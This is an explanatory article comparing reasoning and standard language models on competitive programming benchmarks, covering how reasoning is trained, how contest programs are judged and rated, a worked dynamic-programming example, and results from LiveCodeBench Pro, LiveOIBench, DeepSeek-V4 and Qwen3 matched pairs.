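# Reasoning Models and Standard Models on Hard Algorithmic Programming Problems

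## What is being compared, and on what kind of problem?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Standard models begin their answer almost from the first token. Reasoning models first write out long working, including false starts and corrections, and then answer. Researchers have compared the two kinds on mathematics, science questions and many sorts of code. Programming contest problems became a popular choice for these comparisons because they are hard even for people who have trained for years, and a computer can mark every solution right or wrong.

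### Two ways of answering

In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka defines a reasoning model as one that writes an intermediate text, the reasoning trace, which works through the task step by step before the final answer. He cautions against taking the word "reasoning" literally, as with "neural" in "neural network". OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines reasoning models by their training, as language models taught through reinforcement learning to think through extended chains of thought. The two definitions nearly always cover the same systems. A standard model asked to think step by step will also write a few paragraphs before its code, but it has had no comparable training in making those paragraphs useful, and papers still label it "non-reasoning" or "non-thinking".

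Reasoning models generate far more tokens than standard models. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran twenty models on 584 contest problems that olympiad medallists had annotated. The eight reasoning models averaged between about 11,000 and 35,000 tokens per problem, and the twelve standard models between about 570 and 3,600. Token counts are the usual measure of inference compute, the computation used for answering rather than training, but they are a rough one because a large model generally uses more computation per token than a small one.

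Long traces come from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The model receives a problem, such as a contest task, and writes some working followed by a program. A checker runs the program on tests and returns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to write the kind of text that earned a reward, and this repeats over many problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this kind with its R1 model in January 2025. As Raschka describes it, the reward depended on the final answer and on whether the working stood between the right markers, but not on the working itself. This was enough for the model to learn to explain, backtrack and correct itself, probably because attempts in which it corrects a mistake end in a correct program more often, so training favours self-correction and the longer traces that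 come with it. A sister model, R1-Zero, learned this behaviour from reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples.

R1 always reasoned before answering, and wrote at length even about trivial questions. Later models could either reason first or answer directly. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a setting that controls whether it writes a reasoning trace. When the setting is off, the software puts an empty trace at the start of the reply, and the model goes straight to the answer because it was trained on many such examples.

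An effort level is a finer control of the same kind. It sets how long a model reasons, and developers can train it by penalizing each token heavily when the prompt asks for low effort and lightly or not at all when it asks for high effort. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes of one model, Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained specialist models for the different modes, each with its own length penalty and limit on total text, and then merged them by distillation, training one model to reproduce their outputs.

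Most leading models of 2026 have such a setting. OpenAI's runs from "none" to "max", with the exact range depending on the model, and Google Cloud documents a "thinking level" for the Gemini 3 family. So the comparison is now often between two modes of one model. This lets a researcher hold nearly everything else fixed, a setup called a matched pair.

However, the most capable models increasingly don't allow reasoning to be turned off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 accepts an effort setting of "none", but GPT-6.2 Astra rejects it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that thinking is always on in both models and that a request to disable it returns an error. Some cheaper models still allow it to be turned off, including GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to a model list from the IT company T-Systems. For the strongest systems, outside researchers can compare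 only low effort with high effort. Low effort is an inconsistent baseline because, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude keeps thinking to a minimum at that level and skips it on simple tasks, so only some low-effort answers come with a reasoning trace.

### From statement to verdict

A contest problem is usually a page of text that describes a task and specifies the input and output formats. It also gives the maximum input size, a time limit (often one to three seconds), a memory limit, and a couple of sample inputs with their correct outputs. The contestant submits a program, and an automatic judge compiles it, runs it on hidden tests, and returns a verdict. "Accepted" means that the program gave a correct output within the limits on every test. Any other verdict is a rejection with a short reason, such as "Wrong Answer", "Time Limit Exceeded" or "Runtime Error". Nobody reads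 the code, so a program with a good idea and one bug usually earns no credit.

Whether a program counts as correct therefore depends on the hidden tests. At Codeforces, expert testers deliberately write wrong and slow solutions, and the problem setters add tests until they all fail. Contestants can also "hack" a program by submitting an input that breaks it, and the site adds successful hacks to the final tests. The sample tests printed in the problem statement are too few to replace the hidden ones. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, collected 260 recent Codeforces problems, which had 649 sample tests, or two or three per problem. They had no access to the official tests, so they had a language model write more inputs and ended with 13,691 tests. A benchmark with weaker tests than the original contest will accept some programs that the contest would have rejected.

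Four organisers supply most of the problems in this literature:

- Codeforces is a website with frequent live contests, in divisions for contestants of different strength.
- The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is a competition for university teams, with regional rounds that draw over 70,000 contestants a year and a world final.
- The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the school-age championship, with up to four contestants per country, and it gives partial marks for solving easier versions ("subtasks") of a problem.
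- AtCoder is a Japanese site with regular contests of its own, from beginner level upwards.

The model's prompt is the problem statement that a human contestant would read. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues asked for a C++ program and reminded the model of the limits, but didn't let it compile or run code. OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, to write and run code while it reasons, so it could test a program on the samples before submitting. Scores from the two setups are not comparable, even for the same model.

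### A worked problem: Group Projects

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues describe Codeforces problem 626F, "Group Projects", in detail. The input is a list of numbers and a limit t. The program must count the ways to divide the numbers into groups so that the groups' imbalances add up to at most t. A group's imbalance is its largest number minus its smallest, and a group may have a single member. Because the count can be enormous, the program prints its remainder on division by 1,000,000,007. There are at most 200 numbers, none above 500, t is at most 1,000, and the time limit is two seconds.

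The numbers 2, 4 and 5 can be divided into groups in five ways. Each division has a total, found by subtracting the smallest number in each group from the largest and adding the results. The total is 0 if each number is alone, 1 if 4 and 5 are paired, 2 if 2 and 4 are paired, and 3 if 2 and 5 are paired or all three are together. With t = 2, the answer is 3 because three divisions have a total of at most 2.

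Listing every division works for three numbers but is infeasible for 200, where there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ ways to form just two groups. The standard alternative is dynamic programming, which builds the solution piece by piece and stores only a summary of the earlier steps. Here, the program sorts the numbers and goes through them from smallest to largest. A group is "open" if it will receive another, larger member. The summary consists of the number of open groups, j, and the running imbalance, k. For each pair (j, k), the program stores the number of ways to reach it.

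The obvious way to keep k, subtracting each number that opens a group and adding each number that closes one, gives correct answers but is too slow. k can fall far below zero before it comes back, and its range depends on the sum of all the numbers, which can reach 200 × 500 = 100,000. The method therefore takes about n² · Σa = 200 × 200 × 100,000 = 4 × 10⁹ steps. A compiled program runs very roughly a few hundred million such steps in a second, so the verdict is "Time Limit Exceeded".

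The way out is a small fact about differences. The largest member of a group minus its smallest equals the sum of the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list, from one end of the group to the other. So the program can charge each open group for every gap as it passes. If j groups are open and the next number lies g above the last, k rises by j · g. Now k never falls, and once it exceeds t the program can drop that state for good. After the charge, the next number has four possible roles:

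| Role of the next number | Ways | Open groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forms a group by itself | 1 | j |
| Joins an open group, which stays open | j | j |
| Joins an open group and closes it | j | j − 1 |
| Opens a new group | 1 | j + 1 |

In the small example, a group that starts with the 2 has added 2 to the total when the program reaches the 4. If the group is still open at the 5, it has added 3, which is over the limit, so the program rules out both bad divisions without ever listing them. On the largest inputs, k stays between 0 and 1,000, and the work comes to n² · t = 200 × 200 × 1,000 = 4 × 10⁷ steps, which is a hundredth of what it was and fits easily in the time allowed.

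The finished program is three nested loops around the four additions in the table. Someone who has been told the method can type it in a few minutes. But the problem statement contains no hint of open groups or gaps, and the slower method looks right, passes every small test and fails only on large inputs. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues remark that each step is fairly intuitive, and that the hard parts are inventing the right state, tracking the updates carefully and noticing that the gaps are never negative.

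The difficulty of such a problem depends on its input limits as much as on the task. *Coding Company*, in the CSES problem collection, is nearly the same exercise with at most 100 numbers, none above 100. These limits are small enough that it can be solved without the fact about gaps. The solution in the USACO Guide, a training site for contestants, keeps the subtracting and adding, and shifts k by 5,000 so that it never goes negative.

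### Counting solved problems

The plainest score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Its relative pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. To estimate it, researchers draw n attempts per problem, with n at least k, count the c that pass every test, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 attempts out of 10 pass. Then pass@1 is 0.2, and pass@3 is 1 − C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

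The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which also shows why the score shouldn't be calculated directly from the observed success rate. With an observed rate of 0.2, the direct calculation gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. That estimate is too low on average, because the chance of k failures in a row is a curved function of the success rate, so errors in the measured rate don't cancel out. The shortfall changes with the number of attempts drawn, so two laboratories that drew different numbers of attempts would get different scores for the same model.

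An average also doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. A model with a pass@1 of 20% might have a 20% chance of solving each problem, which would give it a pass@10 of about 89%. Or it might always solve a fifth of the problems and never solve the rest, for a pass@10 of 20%.

### Ratings

Pass rates say nothing about how hard the problems were. Codeforces deals with this by an Elo scale, the system that chess uses, on which every contestant has a rating. Mike Mirzayanov, the site's founder, later put the problems on the same scale. A problem's rating is that of a contestant who would solve it half the time in a typical round. For a solver rated R and a problem rated d, the chance of a solve is

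P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − R)/400)).

A solver has about a 76% chance of solving a problem rated 200 points below the solver's own rating, and a 91% chance at 400 points below. The chance falls to 9% at 400 points above and 0.3% at 1,000 points above. Each 400-point drop in a problem's rating multiplies the odds of solving it (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, wherever on the scale one starts. Benchmarks often divide the scale into difficulty tiers. *LiveCodeBench Pro* classifies problems rated up to 2000 as easy, up to 3000 as medium, and above 3000 as hard. More than 99.9% of Codeforces participants fail to solve problems in the hard tier.

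To rate a model, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues find the value of R that best explains its verdicts on problems of known ratings, while slightly favouring values near a typical one. Their results for OpenAI's o4-mini-high show how this can reverse an impression from raw pass rates. The model solved 75% of the problems that call for a technique called two pointers and 37% of those that call for a segment tree, a more elaborate data structure. But the segment-tree problems were on average about 850 points harder, so its rating was higher for segment trees (2495) than for two pointers (1923).

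Other evaluations place the model in the standings of a real contest and calculate a rating from its rank. On Codeforces, rank depends on the number of problems solved and on penalties for slow solutions and failed submissions. Zheng, Dong and colleagues found that a model's rating changed by up to 394 points depending on whether they submitted its correct attempts first or last. In their tests, DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2,070 in second-division contests and 948 in the fourth division, and one model's average over the same eight contests shifted by 349 points between runs. They also note that DeepSeek-R1 had a rating of 2,029 in one report and 1,530 in a later one.

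The larger of these figures are extremes from a handful of contests. A rating fitted to hundreds of verdicts should be steadier, and it doesn't depend on the order of submissions. It still depends on the choice of contests. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high's rating ranged from 1840 to 2235 depending on the type of round. A 100-point gap between two models in different reports is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the same gap is stronger evidence when both models are tested on the same problems under the same rules.

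The problem ratings also contain errors. Mirzayanov acknowledged in a later post that harder problems in third-division rounds had often been rated too high because strong contestants taking part unofficially had skipped them. Ratings also reflect how difficult problems were for people during a contest, which may differ from how difficult they are for a language model.

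## How far ahead are reasoning models overall?

In the broadest comparison of early 2025, the best reasoning model had a Codeforces rating about 1,100 points above that of the best standard model. The average lead was about 700 points. But the weakest reasoning models did no better than the strongest standard ones, and the lead varies considerably between benchmarks.

### OpenAI's simulated contests

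In February 2025, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compared the company's standard model GPT-4o with three of its reasoning models. GPT-4o had a Codeforces rating of 808, in the 11th percentile of contestants. Among the reasoning models, o1-preview reached 1258 (62nd percentile), o1 reached 1673 (89th), and an early version of its successor, o3, reached 2724 (99.8th). These ratings imply that GPT-4o has about a 3% chance of solving a problem rated 1400, compared with 31% for o1-preview and 83% for o1.

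OpenAI obtained the ratings by simulating twelve contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all held after the models' training data ended. As a further check, it searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to the test problems. Each model could submit ten programs per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed every test. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, which favours a model that can work on every problem at once. OpenAI therefore gave o3 the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. It then rated the model by its ranks among the human contestants.

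The four ratings aren't quite comparable. For o3, OpenAI generated 1,162 programs per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose which to submit. The paper describes no such selection for GPT-4o, o1-preview or o1. For 11 of the 73 problems o3 solved, ten programs chosen at random would probably all have been wrong. On one of these, rated 1700, only 9 of the 1,162 programs were correct, so ten random choices would have included a correct one about 8% of the time, but o3 solved it on its fourth submission.

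Unlike o1, o1-preview was not trained to run code while reasoning, so its 450-point lead over GPT-4o is the closest the paper comes to measuring the effect of reasoning alone. That lead is about half of o1's lead over GPT-4o and less than a quarter of o3's.

### Twenty models on the same problems

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (June 2025) tested models from several companies under the same rules. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues drew its 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and its regional rounds, the IOI and national selection contests, and a few university contests, up to 25 April 2025. They collected problems while the contests were running, before solutions or discussions appeared online. They left out LeetCode, a job-interview practice site, because its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data.

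A world-class contestant can typically solve an easy problem in about 15 minutes using textbook techniques. Medium problems require combining two or more known algorithms with some mathematical insight. In the main comparison, each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The table below lists fourteen of the twenty models in order of rating. It omits the hard tier because all twenty scored 0% on it.

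| Model | Kind | Easy | Medium | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | Reasoning | 83.1% | 53.5% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 70.4% | 25.4% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 77.5% | 16.9% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 56.3% | 9.9% | 1442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | 47.9% | 12.7% | 1334 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Standard | 28.2% | 5.6% | 1006 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 33.8% | 2.8% | 999 |
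| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, maximum reasoning | Reasoning | 36.6% | 1.4% | 992 |
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 version | Standard | 32.4% | 5.6% | 984 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Reasoning | Reasoning | 29.6% | 0.0% | 893 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 23.9% | 0.0% | 889 |
| GPT-4.5 | Standard | 26.8% | 0.0% | 881 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 9.9% | 0.0% | 592 |
| DeepSeek V3, first version | Standard | 12.7% | 0.0% | 557 |

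OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini-high far outperformed GPT-4.1, a standard model from the same company. It solved more than four fifths of the easy problems and more than half of the medium ones, while GPT-4.1 solved under a quarter of the easy problems and none of the medium ones. The difference in rating was 1,227 points. The reasoning model ranked in the top 1.5% of human contestants, while about 64% of contestants ranked above GPT-4.1.

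Five of the eight reasoning models beat every standard model. The other three rank among the best standard models. GPT-4.1 mini, a standard model, is rated 14 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with maximum reasoning, but that difference is too small to be meaningful. Every pass rate in the table is a multiple of 1/71, so each column probably covers 71 problems, and one problem is worth 1.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini solved 20 easy problems and four medium ones, while Claude solved 26 easy problems and one medium one. The two models performed about equally well, even though Claude wrote about seven times as many tokens.

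GPT-4o has a rating of 592 in this comparison and 808 in OpenAI's. OpenAI allowed ten submissions instead of one, used different contests and calculated ratings from ranks, so only the rating gaps between models within each study are comparable.

### Against olympiad contestants

School olympiads allow a different comparison because they give marks for partial solutions. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collects 403 problems from 72 contests held by 14 informatics olympiads between 2023 and 2025. It uses the organisers' own tests, about 60 per problem. Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and only the highest-scoring one counted. For the 46 contests with published human results, *LiveOIBench* also gives the percentage of contestants that each model outscored.

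The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored 82% and 72% of the contestants on average. The best standard model, GPT-4.1, outscored 36%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 32%. GPT-5 fully solved 63% of the problems, compared with 18% for GPT-4.1. No standard model other than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 fully solved 10% or more.

These percentiles are much harder to earn than the ones on Codeforces. Zou and colleagues matched 253 contestants at the 2024 IOI to Codeforces accounts and found a median rating of about 2100. GPT-4.1 scored high enough for a medal in 40% of the contests and for a gold in only 4%. GPT-5 scored high enough for a medal in 89% and for a gold in half.

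The two kinds of model overlap more in *LiveOIBench* than in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. GPT-4.1 did slightly better than Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, outscored only 12% of contestants, the fewest of any model. R1 itself outscored 42%, only six percentage points more than GPT-4.1. R1's rating was 135 points above GPT-4.1's, compared with 553 in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. Counting the best of eight attempts and giving partial marks may both have helped GPT-4.1 more, since R1 had less room to improve on the easier problems and subtasks. R1 also had a fairly tight limit on its output.

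A smaller study from February 2025 found a narrower lead. In *ProBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) submitted programs by nine open models to the original judges of 790 problems from Codeforces and two Chinese sites, Luogu and Nowcoder. The best reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, solved 20.9% on a single attempt, compared with 16.4% for the best standard model, DeepSeek-V3. The only other reasoning model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-o1, solved 5.1% and beat just one of the seven standard models. QwQ was a preview and much weaker than the reasoning models that topped later lists, so these results describe open models at the end of 2024 and don't measure the lead since then.

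### Standard models on the leaderboards of 2026

Leaderboards still list some standard models, mostly old ones. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, ranks 143 entries on the original *LiveCodeBench*, which has over 1,000 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and is easier than *LiveCodeBench Pro*. Vals AI has stopped adding new models because the scores have saturated. In the last update, on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5%.

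Claude Opus 4.5, in 81st place with 75.0%, is the highest entry that is labeled "nonthinking" and also writes short answers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Instruct, a standard model, scores 70.5%, GPT-4.1 scores 54.7%, and GPT-4o scores 43.4%.

The best standard result is about 15 percentage points behind the leader but slightly ahead of two reasoning models from January 2025, o3-mini (71.5%) and DeepSeek R1 (70.2%). Standard models have improved a great deal, and on problems of this level a newer one can match reasoning models from a year earlier. The newer model's score may be somewhat inflated, because the oldest problems date from May 2023 and their solutions have long been online.

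Some leaderboard entries look wrong. The reasoning model o1 scores 50.3%, below GPT-4.1 mini at 58.2%, which is hard to reconcile with o1's results elsewhere. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled "nonthinking" wrote 13,190 tokens per problem, almost exactly as many as the version labelled "thinking". These anomalies probably come from settings or labels more than from ability, and the leaderboard's 143 entries almost certainly include others that are less obvious.

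Standard models are missing from the results on harder problems. Vals AI's *IOI*, updated on 29 October 2026, ranks 46 models on 18 problems from three years of the olympiad, and none of the entries is labelled "nonthinking". Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, while the last entry, Mercury 2.5, scored 2.4%. The scores vary so widely that the absence of the label is a poor guide to how well a model will do.

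The other recent top results also lack a standard model for comparison. For the benchmark of Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, the tracking site Codesota lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887, about 770 points above the leader of June 2025, although the set of problems has changed since then. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system built around a reasoning model won an exhibition match against the finalists of AtCoder's world championship, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. The top systems have improved a lot, but these results don't show how much further ahead of standard models they now are.

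### What else differs between the models

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini-high differ in whether they reason before answering, but also in size, training and other ways that their makers don't disclose. In a comparison of the two, some of these other differences exaggerate the effect of reasoning, and others hide part of it.

Model size seems a better explanation for the overlap in scores between reasoning and standard models than for the reasoning models' lead. QwQ-32B-Preview, with 32 billion parameters, beat DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion and uses 37 billion for any one token. GPT-4.5 also appears to be very large, since it cost Zheng, Cheng and colleagues about 15 cents per problem for fewer than 1,000 tokens, but its rating was only 881. Size does matter a lot among reasoning models, so small ones end up level with large standard models. In the results of Zou and colleagues, Qwen3 models with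 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters outscored 24%, 31%, 35% and 42% of contestants, respectively.

Newer models also tend to be better for reasons unrelated to a reasoning stage. Both versions of DeepSeek V3 in the table are standard models, yet the later one is 427 points ahead, nearly as large a gap as o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o. However, the later version wrote 2,712 tokens per problem, compared with 1,020 for the earlier one, so part of its gain may have come from longer working in the answer itself, similar to what a reasoning model does before answering.

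Different training cutoffs can't easily explain the largest gaps. *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists a cutoff of 31 May 2024 for both o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1, and 30 September 2023 for both o3-mini and GPT-4o. Within each pair, the reasoning model is about 1,200 points ahead. These cutoffs may not cover problems used later in reinforcement learning, so the models in each pair could still have trained on different problems.

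That practice is harder to separate from reasoning. A model that learns to reason by training on contest problems also learns about the problems themselves, and a standard model may have had far less of this training. In OpenAI's paper, further reinforcement learning on coding tasks turned o1 into o1-ioi, a system for the 2024 olympiad, and raised its rating from 1673 to 1807 without any special method of choosing among its programs. This 134-point gain is small compared with o1's 865-point lead over GPT-4o. But o1 had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the gain reflects only the effect of the additional training.

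Benchmark designers call it contamination when a model has seen a problem's solution in training and may reproduce it. Contamination would raise the scores of both reasoning and standard models, so it can exaggerate reasoning models' lead only if they saw more of the solutions or made better use of them.

The direct evidence for leaks is weak. Zou and colleagues found no sharp change in scores around the models' cutoff dates. They also found almost no correlation between the success of one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, and how predictable the text of each problem and its official solution was to that model. A plagiarism detector gave GPT-5's accepted programs a median similarity to the official solutions of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. These checks would detect copying better than a remembered idea written in new code, and an idea is often all that is needed to solve a contest problem.

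In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the ratings of three reasoning models fell in the most recent contests. o4-mini-high dropped from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped to around 1400. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters had begun to choose tasks that models find difficult, to discourage cheating, or that the style of contests had shifted. Ratings would also fall this way if older problems had leaked into the models' training data. To guard against such leaks, Vals AI includes the 2026 olympiad, whose problems came out after the models were trained. Many models do worst on that year's problems, but Gemini 4 Argon solved all of them, so at least the top result doesn't depend on leaks.

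Output limits put reasoning models at a disadvantage because standard models almost never come close to reaching them. A model that reaches its limit before writing a program scores zero. Zou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a limit of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 38,000 and GPT-OSS-120B 128,000, and some of the gap between R1 and the leading models may come from these settings. Newer models can still run out of tokens. In the 2026 olympiad ranking, Claude Sonnet 5 reached its 128,000-token limit on 13 of the 18 problems before writing any code, and Vals AI's software had to let it continue.

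Access to tools can have a larger effect than any of these. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini when the model could run code and make several attempts. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues measured 2116 for o4-mini-high with one attempt and no tools. At medium effort, allowing ten attempts raised the model's rating from 1793 to 2334, and Zheng, Cheng and colleagues conjecture that tools account for most of the remaining 400 or so points. This estimate is rough because OpenAI also used different contests and a different rating method.

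Besides checking a program on the samples, a model that can run code can compare the program's output with that of a slow but reliable solution on many small inputs. OpenAI's entry at the 2025 ICPC World Finals could also run code but had no internet access, as OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky confirmed (Willison, 2025).

Banning tools doesn't make the comparison perfectly fair, either. Without them, o4-mini-high made an unusually large number of compilation errors. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suspect that it learned during training to rely on a compiler rather than get the syntax right the first time. If so, its rating of 2116 understates how often it found the right algorithm.

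## How much of the lead remains when the model is held fixed?

Most of the lead remains in most of the pairs that researchers have tested. DeepSeek-V4 gains about 33 percentage points on *LiveCodeBench* when it reasons, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models gain roughly 570 to 830 rating points on Codeforces. But some Claude models gain only two to four percentage points, and the gain depends heavily on how good the standard version is.

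### Kinds of matched pair

The closest match is an on/off pair, in which testers run the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) once with reasoning and once without. Both modes have the same size, architecture and stored knowledge, but they may have been trained to answer differently, and testers often give them different prompts and output limits.

In a sibling pair, the developer trains a standard model and a reasoning model separately from the same base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. Each model's weights have to support only one style of answering, so each can be as good as the developer can make it. However, the two models differ in their training as well as in how they answer, and the reasoning model has usually had more practice on problems with checkable answers.

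DeepSeek released V3 as a standard model and then built R1, a reasoning model, from the same base. Comparing them controls for size and general knowledge, but the result depends on which release of V3 one uses, because DeepSeek kept improving V3 after R1 came out.

### DeepSeek-V4 in its two modes

The clearest on/off results from 2026 are in *DeepSeek-V4*, which covers a large model, V4-Pro, and a much smaller one, V4-Flash. These are their scores on version 6 of *LiveCodeBench*:

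| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Non-think | Think High | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 55.2% | 88.4% | 33.2 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 56.8% | 89.8% | 33.0 |

V4-Pro fails 43% of the problems with thinking off and 10% at Think High. Think Max lowers the failure rate by a few more points. Model size has a much smaller effect. V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4-Flash, but it scores only 1.6 points higher with thinking off and 1.4 points higher with thinking on. V4-Flash with thinking scores almost 32 points higher than V4-Pro without it.

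Model size matters much more on other tasks. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, V4-Flash scores 23.1% without thinking and V4-Pro scores 45.0%, while thinking at High adds only 1.2 points to V4-Pro's score. Thinking adds 5.8 points on SWE-Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software. On the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a mathematics competition, it raises V4-Pro's score from 31.7% to 94.0%. In how much thinking helps, contest programming therefore resembles contest mathematics more than everyday software work.

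DeepSeek limited the context (the prompt and the answer together) to 8,000 tokens in Non-think mode and 128,000 at Think High. The smaller limit probably cut off few answers, since an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, wrote about 1,800 tokens per problem with thinking off in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* results. But a model that worked through a difficult problem at length in its answer could have run out of room.

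DeepSeek labels the *LiveCodeBench* metric "Pass@1-COT", where COT stands for chain of thought, which suggests that the model could write a short explanation before its code even in Non-think mode. If so, the 33 points are the gain over a model that could already do some reasoning, and the gain over a model that wrote only code would probably be larger.

DeepSeek also tested V4 on 114 problems from 14 first-division Codeforces contests held between May and November 2025. At Think High, V4-Pro had a rating of 2919 and V4-Flash 2816. The results table has no Non-think rating for either model, so there is no measure of how much reasoning helps V4 on problems harder than those in *LiveCodeBench*.

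### Qwen3 at eight sizes

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap. It reports results in both modes for eight models from an older family, six of them with Codeforces ratings. The *LiveCodeBench* problems are from version 5 and date from October 2024 to February 2025.

| Qwen3 model, by parameters | *LiveCodeBench*, off | *LiveCodeBench*, on | Codeforces, off | Codeforces, on |
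|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 billion (22 billion per token) | 35.3% | 70.7% | 1387 | 2056 |
| 32 billion | 31.3% | 65.7% | 1353 | 1977 |
| 30 billion (3 billion per token) | 29.8% | 62.6% | 1267 | 1974 |
| 14 billion | 29.0% | 63.5% | 1200 | 1766 |
| 8 billion | 22.8% | 57.5% | 1110 | 1785 |
| 4 billion | 21.3% | 54.2% | 842 | 1671 |
| 1.7 billion | 11.6% | 33.2% | – | – |
| 0.6 billion | 3.6% | 12.3% | – | – |

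Reasoning adds between 32 and 36 points on *LiveCodeBench* for the models with 4 billion or more parameters. The two smallest models gain less, though the smallest still solves more than three times as many problems with reasoning on. The 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning clearly beats the 235-billion-parameter model without it on both tests. Some of that ability came from larger models, because the Qwen team trained its smaller models to imitate the larger ones' outputs.

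The average rating gain across the six models is about 680 points, close to the average lead of about 700 points in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, where the reasoning and standard models were mostly unrelated. The agreement is partly coincidence, since Qwen's ratings come from other contests and allow up to eight attempts per problem. Still, it makes it hard to attribute most of the lead in unmatched comparisons to size or general quality.

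The prompts favoured the reasoning mode. With reasoning off, the Qwen team used the official *LiveCodeBench* prompt, which allows only the program in the response. With reasoning on, they removed that restriction. The standard mode therefore had no reasoning trace and was not allowed to work through the problem in its answer, so some of the 35-point gain may be due to the difference in prompts.

Two results suggest that the standard mode was otherwise a reasonable baseline. In that mode, the largest Qwen3 model scored 35.3%, slightly above DeepSeek V3 (33.1%) and GPT-4o (32.7%) in the same report and slightly below Llama 4 Maverick (37.2%), and its Codeforces rating was higher than any of theirs. Also, combining two modes in one model lowered its reasoning score. The 32-billion model scored 68.4% on *LiveCodeBench* after its reinforcement learning on reasoning, 67.2% after the team added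 a standard mode, and 65.7% after a final stage of general training. The team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model on the hardest ones. The total loss of 2.7 points is small next to the gain from reasoning.

### Closed models with reasoning off

Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard includes several commercial models in both modes. The table below gives the clearest cases, with DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, for comparison. It leaves out the Gemini pairs because all their "nonthinking" entries produced more than 5,000 tokens per problem.

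| Model | Off | On | Gain | Tokens per problem, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.6% | 80.6% | 38.0 | 1,360 and 8,260 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 46.1% | 79.0% | 32.9 | 2,430 and 9,410 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.9% | 80.7% | 10.8 | 1,820 and 8,730 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 8.6 | 1,530 and 13,470 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 62.6% | 70.2% | 7.6 | 1,240 and 5,820 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 60.4% | 3.8 | 1,870 and 8,830 |
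| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 62.4% | 2.7 | 1,420 and 3,340 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.6% | 66.5% | 1.9 | 1,240 and 5,330 |

The gain from reasoning ranges from 2 to 38 points on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast are three points apart with reasoning on and 32 points apart with it off, so the difference in their gains comes almost entirely from their standard modes. Anthropic may have put more effort into Claude's direct answers, or xAI may have meant Grok's direct mode for simple requests, but neither explanation has much to do with what reasoning can achieve.

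The full set also includes many easy problems, and Vals AI found that existing models were nearly perfect on them. A problem that both modes solve adds nothing to the gain, which is probably one reason DeepSeek V3.2 gains only 11 points here.

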